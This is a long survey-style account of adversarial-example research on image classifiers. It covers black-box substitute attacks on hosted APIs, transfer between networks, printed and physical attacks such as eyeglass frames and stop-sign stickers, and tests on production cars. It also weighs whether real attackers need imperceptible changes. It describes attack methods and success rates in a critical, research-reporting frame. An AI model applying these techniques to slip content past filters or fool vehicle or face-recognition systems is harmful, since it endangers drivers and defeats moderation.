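These targets were classifiers trained for the experiment, not products that anyone relied on. MetaMind, Amazon and Google each let customers upload labeled data and then trained a classifier on it automatically. The researchers uploaded the MNIST digits to their own accounts and attacked the resulting classifiers. The companies chose the training methods and kept the models hidden, so the researchers were attacking unknown models. But they knew the task and had supplied the training data, though they did not use most of it in the attack.

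The targets were also simple and not very accurate, misreading 5% to 8% of ordinary digits, while the much older LeNet design misread under 1%. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) warns against confusing two Google services. The Prediction API, used in the 2016 experiment, learned from the user's own data, while Cloud Vision, which the 2018 paper attacked, came already trained on large amounts of Google's data.

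*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* also tests a harder task, recognizing 43 classes of German traffic signs in small color pictures. The target, a network on the team's own computer, misclassified 64% to 69% of the signs altered by up to 0.3, depending on the substitute. The attacks started from 500 or 1,000 pictures, which by the doubling formula means 32,000 or 64,000 queries. The number of queries therefore rises with the complexity of the task, and the paper says that more complex inputs and models would increase the resources the attack needs.

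Still, the experiment answered the point Lipton had raised. His spammer could see which e-mails the filter marked as spam, and the attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* needs only that kind of access to its target. Nobody tried the attack on e-mail, where a sender can't shift every word by a few percent, so it isn't known whether it would have beaten Google's spam filter.

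### When secrecy makes no difference

The substitute attack also affected the debate about defenses. Several defenses of the time hid the slopes that an attacker follows, which the paper calls gradient masking. One was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first network's probabilities and so makes the second network's output nearly flat around each training picture. A one-step attack computed on the distilled network mostly failed, but the same attack computed on a substitute succeeded, because the substitute had ordinary slopes and distillation had hardly moved the network's boundaries.

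Adversarial training gave more mixed results. The team trained digit networks on examples altered by up to 0.15 or 0.3, then attacked each network directly and through a substitute model.

| Change used in training | Change used in attack | Errors, direct attack | Errors, attack through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
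| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Against the network trained on the smaller changes, an attacker without the weights did considerably better than one who used them. Lipton and his critics had both assumed that access to the model could only help. Access does help an attacker who uses it well, but a simple attack that follows the target's own slopes can fail where those slopes are misleading. The network trained on larger changes resisted both attacks much better. However, these figures cover only the one-step attack, so they give little indication of what a more patient attacker could have done.

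### Attacking a model of unknown type

An attacker who knows nothing about the target can't be sure it is a neural network, so Papernot and colleagues tested whether substitutes can imitate other kinds of model. After ten rounds, deep substitutes gave the same answer as the target on about 77% to 83% of ordinary digits when the target was a deep network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine or a nearest neighbor model, but on only about 48% when it was a decision tree. Support vector machines were poor substitutes for every target except another support vector machine. They agreed with the deep network and the logistic regression on about 12% of digits, hardly better than guessing.

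The team concluded that existing machine learning methods are in general vulnerable to black-box attacks "regardless of their structure". It compared adversarial examples to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, and said that systems in use should check their inputs. The comparison fits the attacker's position, since both attacks arrive through the channel that ordinary users have. But the general conclusion goes well beyond tests on ten kinds of digit. Deep networks had resisted most of the digits altered to fool other kinds of model, so the choice of substitute model made a large difference.

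An attacker who lacks access to a model can also steal it. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues recovered the exact weights of some classifiers hosted by Amazon and BigML by solving equations based on the classifiers' outputs. They needed 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 weights of a small neural network that they ran on their own computer. Building a substitute takes far fewer queries because it only has to make mistakes similar to the original model's.

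### Photographs and a commercial service

The work described so far used digits and small pictures of signs. In November 2016, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested transfer on photographs in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five well-known ImageNet networks and 100 pictures that all five classified correctly. They also distinguished two kinds of success that earlier work had often treated as one. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the label the attacker chose.

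The table shows how often each network failed on examples made for one of the other four networks, and on examples made for all four together. The ranges cover the four single-network results.

| Network under attack | Any wrong label, one source | Any wrong label, four sources | Chosen label, one source | Chosen label, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
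| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |
| *Typical change, in brightness steps* | *23* | *17* | *23* | *30* |

An adversarial example made for one network that classifies photographs easily fools others, but they almost never give the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted. Making the example for several networks at once can overcome this, because a perturbation that works on four different networks is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

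Liu and colleagues could fool a network they had access to with changes of less than 2 steps out of 255, about as small as those of 2013, but these examples did not transfer well to other networks. The examples that did transfer needed changes around ten times as large, which a person comparing the two pictures would probably notice. So for photographs, imperceptible changes and attacks without access to the network were largely separate results, although people often spoke of them together.

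The team then sent its pictures to Clarifai, a company that sold image labeling as a service. They didn't know its model or training data, its labels differed from ImageNet's, and they used none of its answers to build their attack. Most of the non-targeted examples fooled it. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the real subject to 57% of the targeted examples made for VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made for four networks. It gave labels close to the chosen target less often, for 2% and 18% respectively. For a picture of a rosehip altered toward "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, it returned labels including "Buddha" and "temple".

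The researchers themselves judged whether a label was close enough, and the percentages are rough because each group had only 100 pictures. But this is much stronger evidence than the experiments on MetaMind, Amazon and Google that an attacker doesn't need access to the model, because these attackers had no part in training the target.

The low targeted rates are less reassuring when any error serves the attacker's purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when there are only two classes, as in most security software. If a filter sorts pictures into "allowed" and "banned", any error on a banned picture lets it through. Clune's advertiser doesn't need the filter to give a particular wrong label either. His masked terrorist can avoid recognition through any error, but needs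 a targeted one to pass as a particular security agent.

An attacker who needs only one success can also try repeatedly, so a success rate that looks poor in a research paper can be enough. If 18% of targeted examples work and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 86%. In practice, the attempts are unlikely to be independent, and a service may block an account after a few failures.

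### Why the examples transfer

The 2016 papers agreed that adversarial examples transfer, but gave different reasons. The one-step attack uses only the sign of the slope at each pixel, so it would produce the same perturbation for two networks if all these signs matched. Consistent with the linear explanation, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* found that the signs for its substitutes and a target network matched far more often than they would by chance, especially in the middle of the picture, where the digit is.

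Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to each other, and took this as evidence against the linear explanation for ImageNet. But when they plotted the networks' decision boundaries around a photograph, the boundaries lined up well. They also found a small hole in the region where VGG-16 gave the correct label. An image in that hole fools VGG-16 but none of the other networks, which may be why very small perturbations often fail to transfer.

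The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Two random directions in a space of 150,000 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. An assumed cosine of 0.05 would look like a right angle on most plots, but a perturbation that aligned with the direction toward the second network's boundary would still move an image about 19 times as far toward it as random noise of the same size. That could be enough to cross the boundary if the perturbation is large, as the ones that transferred were.

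A later, more general explanation for transfer is that networks learn the same fragile patterns from similar data. But *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) still described the causes of transfer as poorly understood, and noted that transfer does not always hold. Without knowing why examples transfer, it is hard for defenders to tell which models would be safe from them.

### Which systems an outsider could fool

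By the end of 2016, researchers had shown that an attacker could fool two sorts of commercial system without access to the model. A few thousand queries were enough to fool simple digit classifiers hosted on machine learning platforms, and a photo-labelling service could be made to give wrong labels without any queries. In both cases the attacker could reliably cause an error, but usually couldn't choose which one, and needed larger changes than those of 2013. Goodfellow's lecture in October 2016 precisely described the digit classifiers as "real classifiers trained by remotely hosted API". The blog post *When DNNs go wrong* was less precise in February 2017, stating that "you don't need access to a model in order to successfully attack it".

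The premise that attackers would gain from adversarial examples still rested on what spammers and malware authors had done to other kinds of software. No one had profited from making Clarifai mislabel an image as a temple, and none of these experiments got a banned picture past a working filter. For a website that accepts uploads, the experiments were still close to a real attack, because the researchers had sent their files to Clarifai as any user would. For a car or a face recognition system at a door, the attacker controls an object in front of a camera rather than the pixels that reach the network, and the black-box experiments had not tested that route.

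## Whether the perturbations survive cameras and the physical world

Before an image from a camera reaches a network, the lens blurs it, the sensor adds noise, software adjusts the colors, and the system crops or shrinks the result. The perturbations of 2013 were so small that it was reasonable to expect these changes to erase them.

In a March 2016 Popular Science article, Allison Bishop, a security researcher at Columbia University, questioned two attacks that researchers had suggested against driverless cars. One was to feed an altered picture straight into the car's image system, and the other was to put the perturbation on a real road sign. Bishop thought the first was pointless, because an attacker who controls the camera's feed can show the car any picture and doesn't need an adversarial example. She doubted that the second would work, because the low-resolution cameras in driverless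 cars of the time probably couldn't pick up such slight marks.

The first systematic test of printed adversarial examples appeared in July 2016. The next month, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues still wrote in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) that they knew of nobody who had made a harmless-looking object that an image classifier would misclassify in a photograph.

### Printed photographs

The test came from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They proceeded as follows:

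1. Alter ImageNet photographs to fool the classifier Inception v3, whose weights they had, changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps.
2. Print the originals and the altered versions on an office printer, with QR codes in the corners of each page.
3. Photograph the pages by hand with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead.
4. Use the codes to find the corners of the page, straighten the photo and cut out each picture.
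5. Run Inception on the cut-out pictures.

The team deliberately did not closely control the light, distance or angle, so that accidental variation might destroy the perturbations. But it did not look for extreme conditions.

To measure how many adversarial examples the process ruined, the team defined a destruction rate:

d = Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X′)) · C(T(X′)) / Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X′))

Here X is an original picture, X′ is its altered version, and T stands for printing, photographing and cropping. C is 1 if the network labels a picture correctly and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all the pictures. The denominator counts the pictures that the network labels correctly before the alteration and incorrectly after it. The numerator counts the ones among these that it labels correctly again in the photograph. If 48 altered files fool the network and it labels 6 of them correctly after printing and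 photographing, the destruction rate is 6/48, or 12.5%.

The team compared three ways to make the examples. The first was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. The second repeats that calculation many times, changing each pixel by one brightness level at a time. The third also takes many small steps, but toward the label to which the network gives the lowest probability, such as "airplane" for a picture of a dog. The table gives the destruction rates for 102 randomly chosen photographs in each experiment.

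| Largest change per pixel | One step | Many steps, any wrong label | Many steps, least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

The cruder, one-step method survived photographing much better. When the team gave Inception the files directly, with changes of up to 16 steps in pixel value, it correctly labeled 36.3% of the one-step pictures and only 1.0% of the pictures altered toward the least likely label. In the photographs, it correctly labeled 36.4% of the one-step pictures and 60.0% of those altered toward the least likely label. It correctly labeled 71% to 80% of the photographed originals.

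Kurakin and colleagues attributed this difference to how fine the patterns produced by each method are. Many small steps produce a subtle pattern that fools the network very efficiently but depends on exact pixel values, which a camera does not preserve. A single large step produces a coarser pattern that can still work after losing some detail.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The team used only pictures whose altered files had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence, expecting them to survive better. They did with the one-step method, but with the repeated method aimed at any wrong label, this selection raised the destruction rate at 16 steps from 40.4% to 60.0%. The repeated steps had apparently reached high confidence through fine adjustments, which the camera then destroyed.

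These results partly support Bishop. At 2 steps, about the size of the changes in 2013, Inception got 65.7% of the photographed originals right and 54.5% of the photographed pictures altered by the one-step method. For pictures altered toward the least likely label, the gap was only three percentage points. With about 100 pictures in each group, either gap could be partly or wholly due to chance. At 16 steps, the effect clearly survived the camera, and the paper describes changes of that size as looking like slight noise, if people notice them at all.

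The team also applied some of the camera's effects separately, to 1,000 pictures altered by up to 16 steps. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples made with the first two methods and fewer than 20% of the rest. Blur, noise and JPEG compression did far more damage, destroying up to 80% or 90% of the examples made through many small changes.

In these experiments the attacker had the network's weights. The team later showed several prints to a phone app, TensorFlow Camera Demo, which uses a different model. The app recognized an unaltered print of a washer but mislabeled the altered versions. This shows that an example can survive both a camera and a change of model, but the team did not measure how often.

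Kurakin and colleagues considered their success rates a lower bound because they had not accounted for the camera when they designed the perturbations. That is fair, but the setup also helped the attacker. The QR codes let the software correct any tilt and align each picture exactly with the network's input. Without such codes, a car's vision system has to find a small sign in a crowded scene while the distance and angle keep changing, and the attacker usually doesn't know what model it uses.

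### Eyeglass frames and voice commands

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, presented in October 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues designed their attack for a camera from the start. They printed patterns on eyeglass frames and wore them in front of a face recognition system. They could make large changes, but only to the pixels that the frames covered.

They distinguished "dodging", where the wearer wants the system to take them for anybody else, from impersonation, where the wearer wants to be taken for one particular person. The first three authors wore the glasses, and dodging worked at least 80% of the time. Success at impersonation varied a lot. A white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time and a South Asian woman passed as a Middle Eastern man 88% of the time, but a Middle Eastern man passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time. Three wearers are too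 few to predict the rate for somebody else.

The main experiments were white-box. Sharif and colleagues started with a published face recognition network and trained new final layers on about 40 pictures of each person. This gave them two networks, one for recognizing 10 people and one for 143, and both correctly identified about 97% of unaltered test pictures. The wearers had to be among the people the networks were trained to recognize, because the networks would have misidentified anyone else anyway, making a dodging test meaningless. The team also reported impersonating people on a commercial system without knowing its internals, but the rates above don't come from that system.

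Even so, the glasses were closer to a usable attack than the mask Clune imagined in 2015. The wearer controls only their own appearance, and may want to avoid surveillance or unlock someone else's phone. The frames are plainly visible but need not look like an attack. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous.

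In parallel work on sound, Carlini and colleagues had already targeted a product that people used, Google's speech recognition. They took spoken commands such as "turn on airplane mode" and removed features that help people understand speech but that the recognizer doesn't need. They didn't know how the recognizer worked, so they adjusted the sound by trial and error until a phone still recognized the command but a person had difficulty understanding it.

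They then played the commands through loudspeakers about three meters from two phones, over background noise. The phones recognized 60% of the garbled commands and 85% of the normal ones. Paid listeners understood two of the three garbled commands less than a quarter of the time, but understood the third, "call 911," 94% of the time. The attack failed beyond about 3.5 meters. These sounds are more like fooling images than adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because they are made by garbling a command until people can't recognize it, rather than by hiding a command in a harmless sound. But they showed that a carefully constructed input can still work after passing through the air and a cheap microphone.

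### Stop signs seen from a moving car

A car photographs a sign many times as it approaches. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this protects the car, because a perturbation might fool the network from one distance but not from the others, and the car can take a majority vote over many frames.

They tested this on YOLO, an object detector, which finds objects in a scene as well as labeling them. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs in three ways, two of which allowed changes of up to 51 brightness steps, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed them from two distances. The perturbations had the following destruction rates:

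| Method | From 0.5 meters | From 1.5 meters |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 78% | 82% |
| Many steps | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS, the 2013 method | 51% | 93% |

They also attached large printed signs over a real stop sign and drove toward it with a camera on the windshield. The detector mislabeled one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames but labeled it correctly in all the others. Otherwise, it recognized the altered signs about as well as unaltered prints.

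This is good evidence that perturbations designed for a single picture don't reliably fool a detector in a moving car, but weaker evidence about distance. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered prints from 1.5 meters, so the rates in the last column seem to be based on about 28 signs. Lu and colleagues also admitted that much of their attack targeted parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. They had not tried to make a perturbation that works from many viewpoints.

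The paper's argument was more tentative than its title. It left open whether anyone could build examples that work under most viewing conditions, and suggested that if no one could, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

OpenAI soon produced a picture of a cat that a network misclassified at many different sizes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, then extended the approach to solid objects. An ordinary attack looks for a picture x′ that raises the probability of the wrong label. Theirs looks for one that raises it on average over random viewing conditions t, by maximizing

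E[log P(wrong label | t(x′)) − λ · D(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t(x′) is what the camera would record under one set of conditions, such as a particular distance, rotation and lighting. E is the average over many such sets of conditions, D is the visible color difference from the original object x, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes that difference. At each step, the program simulates a batch of views and changes the object's surface in the direction that most improves the average result across the batch. For printed objects, it also simulates camera noise and the 3D printer's color errors.

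In the paper's October 2017 version, the team 3D-printed an altered toy turtle and an altered baseball and photographed each from 100 viewpoints. Inception v3 labeled the turtle a rifle, the wrong label the team had chosen, in 82 photographs and a turtle in only 2. It labeled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. It labeled unaltered prints correctly every time.

So the answer to Lu and colleagues' question was yes, at least when the attacker has the classifier's weights. Cameras still limited the attacker, because perturbations that worked over a wider range of conditions generally had to be larger. Athalye and colleagues said they had demonstrated conclusively that adversarial examples are "a practical concern in real-world systems". This goes too far, since they had not tested a deployed system.

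Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, came closer to the situation Lu's team had described. They designed black and white stickers that look like graffiti, using simulated changes and photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles. They confined the stickers to parts of the sign where the network seemed most sensitive, and penalized colors that a printer can't reproduce, a technique they took from the work on eyeglass frames.

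Perturbations stuck on a real stop sign led a classifier to label it "Speed Limit 45" in photographs from all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested. In video filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour, the classifier gave that label in 84.8% of the frames tested (every tenth frame). For a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, the corresponding figures were 80% of photographs and 87.5% of video frames.

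The team used its own classifiers and had access to their weights. It also cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When it cropped less precisely, the share of pictures given the chosen wrong label fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although the first still mislabeled 90% of the pictures and the second all of them.

Eykholt and colleagues agreed with part of Bishop's objection. They wrote that a perturbation works only if a camera can register it, which puts a physical limit on how imperceptible it can be. They therefore made the marks large enough for the camera to see and ordinary enough for people to ignore.

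### Classifiers and detectors

The next dispute was over the careful cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of the stickered and poster-covered signs. Both detectors recognized the altered signs about as well as real ones.

They argued that an attack on a sign classifier is no particular threat by itself, because a car never receives a neatly cropped picture of a sign and needs a detector to find it. A classifier is easier to fool than a detector because accurate cropping and resizing removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are rarely centered on the object, so a pattern has to work wherever it falls in the box. A detector can also use what surrounds the sign. The attacked classifiers had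 also shrunk each sign to 32 by 32 pixels, which may have reduced the number of pixels an attacker had to change.

This was a sound criticism of the claim about cars, but the team was careful to say only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune. By December, three of the same four researchers had fooled one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) adjusted a single pattern to work across many frames of video from a camera approaching stop signs.

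The researchers made three patterns, all of which reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when added digitally to videos. Two of them only occasionally worked as printed signs. The third, which distorted the sign much more, stopped the detector from recognizing the sign in a video taken from a passing car, although the researchers noted that low contrast with a tree behind the sign might have contributed. They could fool the detector on a single digital image with a tiny change, so a physical attack was possible but required a much larger change.

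Attacks that used large, obvious changes worked better. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted their method to attack YOLO v2. The detector missed the altered stop sign in about 85% of video frames indoors. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with a full poster and 63.5% with stickers. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, which the team had not used to design it, in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors. The team left tests with moving vehicles and real autonomous cars for later work. *ShapeShifter* (2018) described another attack on Faster R-CNN, with changes so large that a person would probably notice them.

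### Tests on production cars

A car maker's system is harder to attack than a laboratory detector because the attacker can't inspect the model and the car doesn't have to react to every frame. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind, using altered speed limit signs in real driving conditions. But success against one system is weak evidence about others.

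Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands popular in the United States, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They reproduced three published sticker attacks, including the one by Eykholt's team, and designed each on two publicly available detectors. They tried to hide stop signs from two of the cars and 25-mile-an-hour signs from three, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, and ran each combination three times.

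Two combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% the original papers reported for transfer between research models. Both successful attacks hid stop signs from the same car, but neither could hide a speed limit sign from it. The team reported the two successes to the manufacturer.

The tests took place at 5 miles an hour on a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to its driver at the right time. The experiment didn't test whether a car would drive through an intersection, and the driver could still see the stop sign behind the stickers.

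Wang and colleagues thought the rate might be low partly because many cars keep signs in memory after detecting them. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work whenever the car could detect the sign, because a single correct detection is enough to store it.

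How a car combines detections from several frames makes a large difference. Suppose that a detector misses an altered sign 72.5% of the time, as YOLO did with the outdoor poster, and that the car runs it on ten frames. If the errors were independent, the detector would miss the sign in at least six frames about 89% of the time, so the attack would usually succeed against a car that goes by the majority. But it would miss the sign in all ten only 4% of the time, so the attack would usually fail if one detection were enough. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure for all ten would probably be higher.

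But memory cannot explain all the results. The one car that did not remember signs also resisted all six attacks on it, and the car the team fooled did remember them. Differences between the hidden models must matter too, and an attacker has no easy way to know in advance which cars are vulnerable.

These measurements are hard to reconcile with how some researchers still describe the danger. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, called adversarial perturbations imperceptible to human eyes and "a huge risk" to AI in automated driving. Most of the attacks Wang's team tried failed, even though they used visible stickers.

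If a car remembers signs, making it detect one that isn't there is easier than hiding a real one, because the attack has to work only once. A pattern that fooled the detector in 10% of looks would succeed at least once in ten looks about 65% of the time, again assuming independent errors. Wang and colleagues tried only to hide signs from the four cars, so their 6.67% figure doesn't measure how often an attacker could make those cars report a false one.

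## Whether an attacker needs the change to be imperceptible

The 2013 result was striking because the change was imperceptible, so the mistake couldn't be explained by the altered image of a dog looking a little like an ostrich. But an attacker wants a system to make a mistake, and what a person sees matters only if that person could stop the attacker or has to cooperate.

Depending on the situation, an attacker may have to meet one or more of three requirements:

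1. A person who compares the altered input with the original must not notice a difference.
2. A person who sees only the altered input must not find it suspicious.
3. The altered input must still be usable, so that a customer can read an advertisement, for example.

Requiring a change to be imperceptible is much stricter than requiring it not to arouse suspicion, because it assumes that the viewer has the original to compare. Someone who meets a stranger in patterned glasses has no picture of the stranger's face without them.

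### Who is looking, and what they would do

Suppose an attacker wants a driverless car to ignore a stop sign. Few pedestrians or other drivers would do anything about stickers or graffiti on the sign. The attacker could also put a bag over it or knock it down, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. If someone is supervising the car, an imperceptible change is a worse choice than removing the sign, because the supervisor still sees a stop sign and can brake, while a missing sign may fool both the supervisor and the car.

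Subtly altering a stop sign has some advantages over removing it. The city will replace a missing sign, whereas stickers might stay up for months. An attacker who wants only one company's cars to fail also needs a sign that still stops everybody else. But for these purposes the marks can be visible as long as they look ordinary.

The success of an attack with the conspicuous eyeglass frames of 2016 depends on whether there is a guard and what the guard checks. At an unattended door, nobody sees the frames. A guard who only watches for odd behavior would probably let someone in conspicuous glasses pass. A guard who compares each face with the picture the system matched to it would stop an impostor however subtle the pattern was, because the impostor would not look like the person in the picture. Gilmer and his co-authors thought an attacker facing a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise,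 which could fool both the guard and the camera.

A visual ad blocker recognizes advertisements by their appearance and hides them. The person viewing the page installed the blocker, so they are on the defender's side, but once an ad is on their screen they can do little except close the page or report the failure. They would do that because they can see an ad, whether or not they can see a perturbation. The advertiser needs the ad to be readable and reasonably attractive, but can design it from scratch, so it doesn't have to match an original.

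Someone who sells banned pictures through a website with an automatic filter doesn't need the change to be imperceptible. The buyers also want the pictures to get past the filter, so they will put up with noise, a thick border or strange colors as long as they can recognize what a picture shows. A human moderator may also look at it, perhaps after a complaint, but an imperceptible change doesn't help there because the moderator still sees a banned picture.

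An attacker therefore needs the change to be imperceptible only under an unusual combination of conditions. Somebody has to examine the input before the system acts on it, know what the original looked like, and be ready to reject the input at any sign of tampering. It must also be the case that nobody checks the system's answer, because anyone who can see that a picture shows a dog would know that "ostrich" is wrong.

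### A search for a case that requires it

Gilmer and colleagues, a team from Google Brain and Princeton that included Goodfellow, looked for a real product or service that somebody would have a reason to attack and where only an indistinguishable change would work. To organize the search, they sorted attackers by what each was free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
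| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise worn past guards who don't know the faces of banned visitors |
| Anything that delivers a certain content or function | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

In many of their scenarios, the attacker would benefit from a subtler attack, which would be easier to deny or could be used for longer. But an attacker who could not make a subtle change would make an obvious one. People who illegally stream boxing matches already crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers accept the result.

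The team also examined scenarios that other researchers had used to justify work on small perturbations. The most promising was a license plate altered to defeat traffic cameras, because the driver would want it to look normal if the police stopped the car. But people can review the photographs, and a driver can contest a mistaken ticket in court, so a plate that only confuses the software achieves little. Drivers can already buy a clear spray meant to overexpose the plate in photographs, which would also defeat a human reviewer. Another scenario was a check altered so that a bank's machine reads a larger amount. A teller who compares the check with the transaction would notice the mismatch, so ordinary forgery may work better.

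Failing to find an example doesn't prove that none exists, and Gilmer and his co-authors called their scenarios sketches, made without knowing all the facts about the systems involved. Their review of the research is stronger evidence. They found well over fifty recent papers on defenses that used much the same rules: the attacker receives a randomly chosen test input and may change it only within a small fixed limit. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, but hardly any discussed a real system at length.

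In a small experiment, Gilmer and his co-authors showed that a network can resist small changes but fail on larger ones that leave the image readable. They tested the best defended network for MNIST digits at the time, by Madry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they changed the background around each digit without any limit, the digits were still readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line at a random angle across the image, which requires no knowledge of the model. In half of the cases, they needed at most about six tries to cause an error.

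### Easier ways to get the same result

Bishop's objection in Popular Science was that someone who controls a car's camera feed can just show the car another picture. The objection extends to other systems, because an attacker with enough access to insert a perturbation can often do something simpler. In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris applied the same reasoning to hospitals in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Researchers had worried that someone might alter a medical scan to make a classifier report cancer, but an intruder who can reach the scan undetected could more easily change the patient's written record.

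This objection is much weaker for systems that accept uploads. Someone selling banned pictures controls every pixel of the file but can't send a different picture, because buyers want the banned one. The seller is also allowed to choose what to upload, so having that control doesn't suggest an easier way into the website.

When any error will do, an attacker may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and his co-authors described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes that the system gets one wrong. They found that users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs in photographs, had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Many defenses against small perturbations make this kind of attack easier because they cause more errors on ordinary pictures.

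Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper includes his view in a separate section. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find one easily, repeat it and use it against other models. The one-step method tries only one of the vast number of possible small changes to each picture, but on most undefended networks that change is very likely to cause an error. His argument is strongest when the attacker needs one particular picture to get through, as when a seller wants to get a banned picture past a filter, because the filter's errors on unrelated pictures don't help.

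### Small changes as a controlled test

If few attackers need imperceptible changes, researchers need another reason to study them. Goodfellow gave one in his 2018 lecture, which he wrote up in June, a month before the paper with Gilmer appeared. Testing a classifier on unusual images requires a correct label for each one, and paying people to label them is slow and expensive. If a change is too small to turn one kind of object into another, the altered image can keep the original's label, so a computer can run the whole test.

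Goodfellow called it a common misconception that researchers want perturbations to be imperceptible. In his view, the limit on a perturbation's size serves to keep the correct label the same, so researchers should set it as high as that allows. Ideally, they would test every possible image. He compared the small-perturbation game to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient, and said that the game was "not a current, applied security problem".

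He had hoped that some simple method would win this game and also work on images that are harder to test, but none did. The best results came from training networks directly against the perturbations used in the test, and this did not protect them against other kinds of change. Even Madry's network for digits failed when an attacker measured the size of a change differently.

The controlled test is therefore more informative when a network fails than when it passes. An attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones, so a network that fails on small changes is vulnerable to that attacker too, if the attacker can deliver them. But a network that resists small changes may still fail when someone draws a line through the digit. The networks tested in 2013 failed, so the result remains good evidence of a general weakness even if no attacker would copy the method.

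### What real attackers have done

Evidence about actual attackers is scarce. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from an attacker calculating gradients, the slopes used in most of the attacks described so far.

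They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning software detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tactics known for decades. They saw no sign that the attackers had used gradients, but admitted that this is extremely hard to prove, since they couldn't tell from a finished web page how its maker designed it.

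The team also studied a 2021 contest in which participants tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place entrants used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack in queries, which leaves out the time people spend on it. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defenses against them, and only three of those gave any cost in money.

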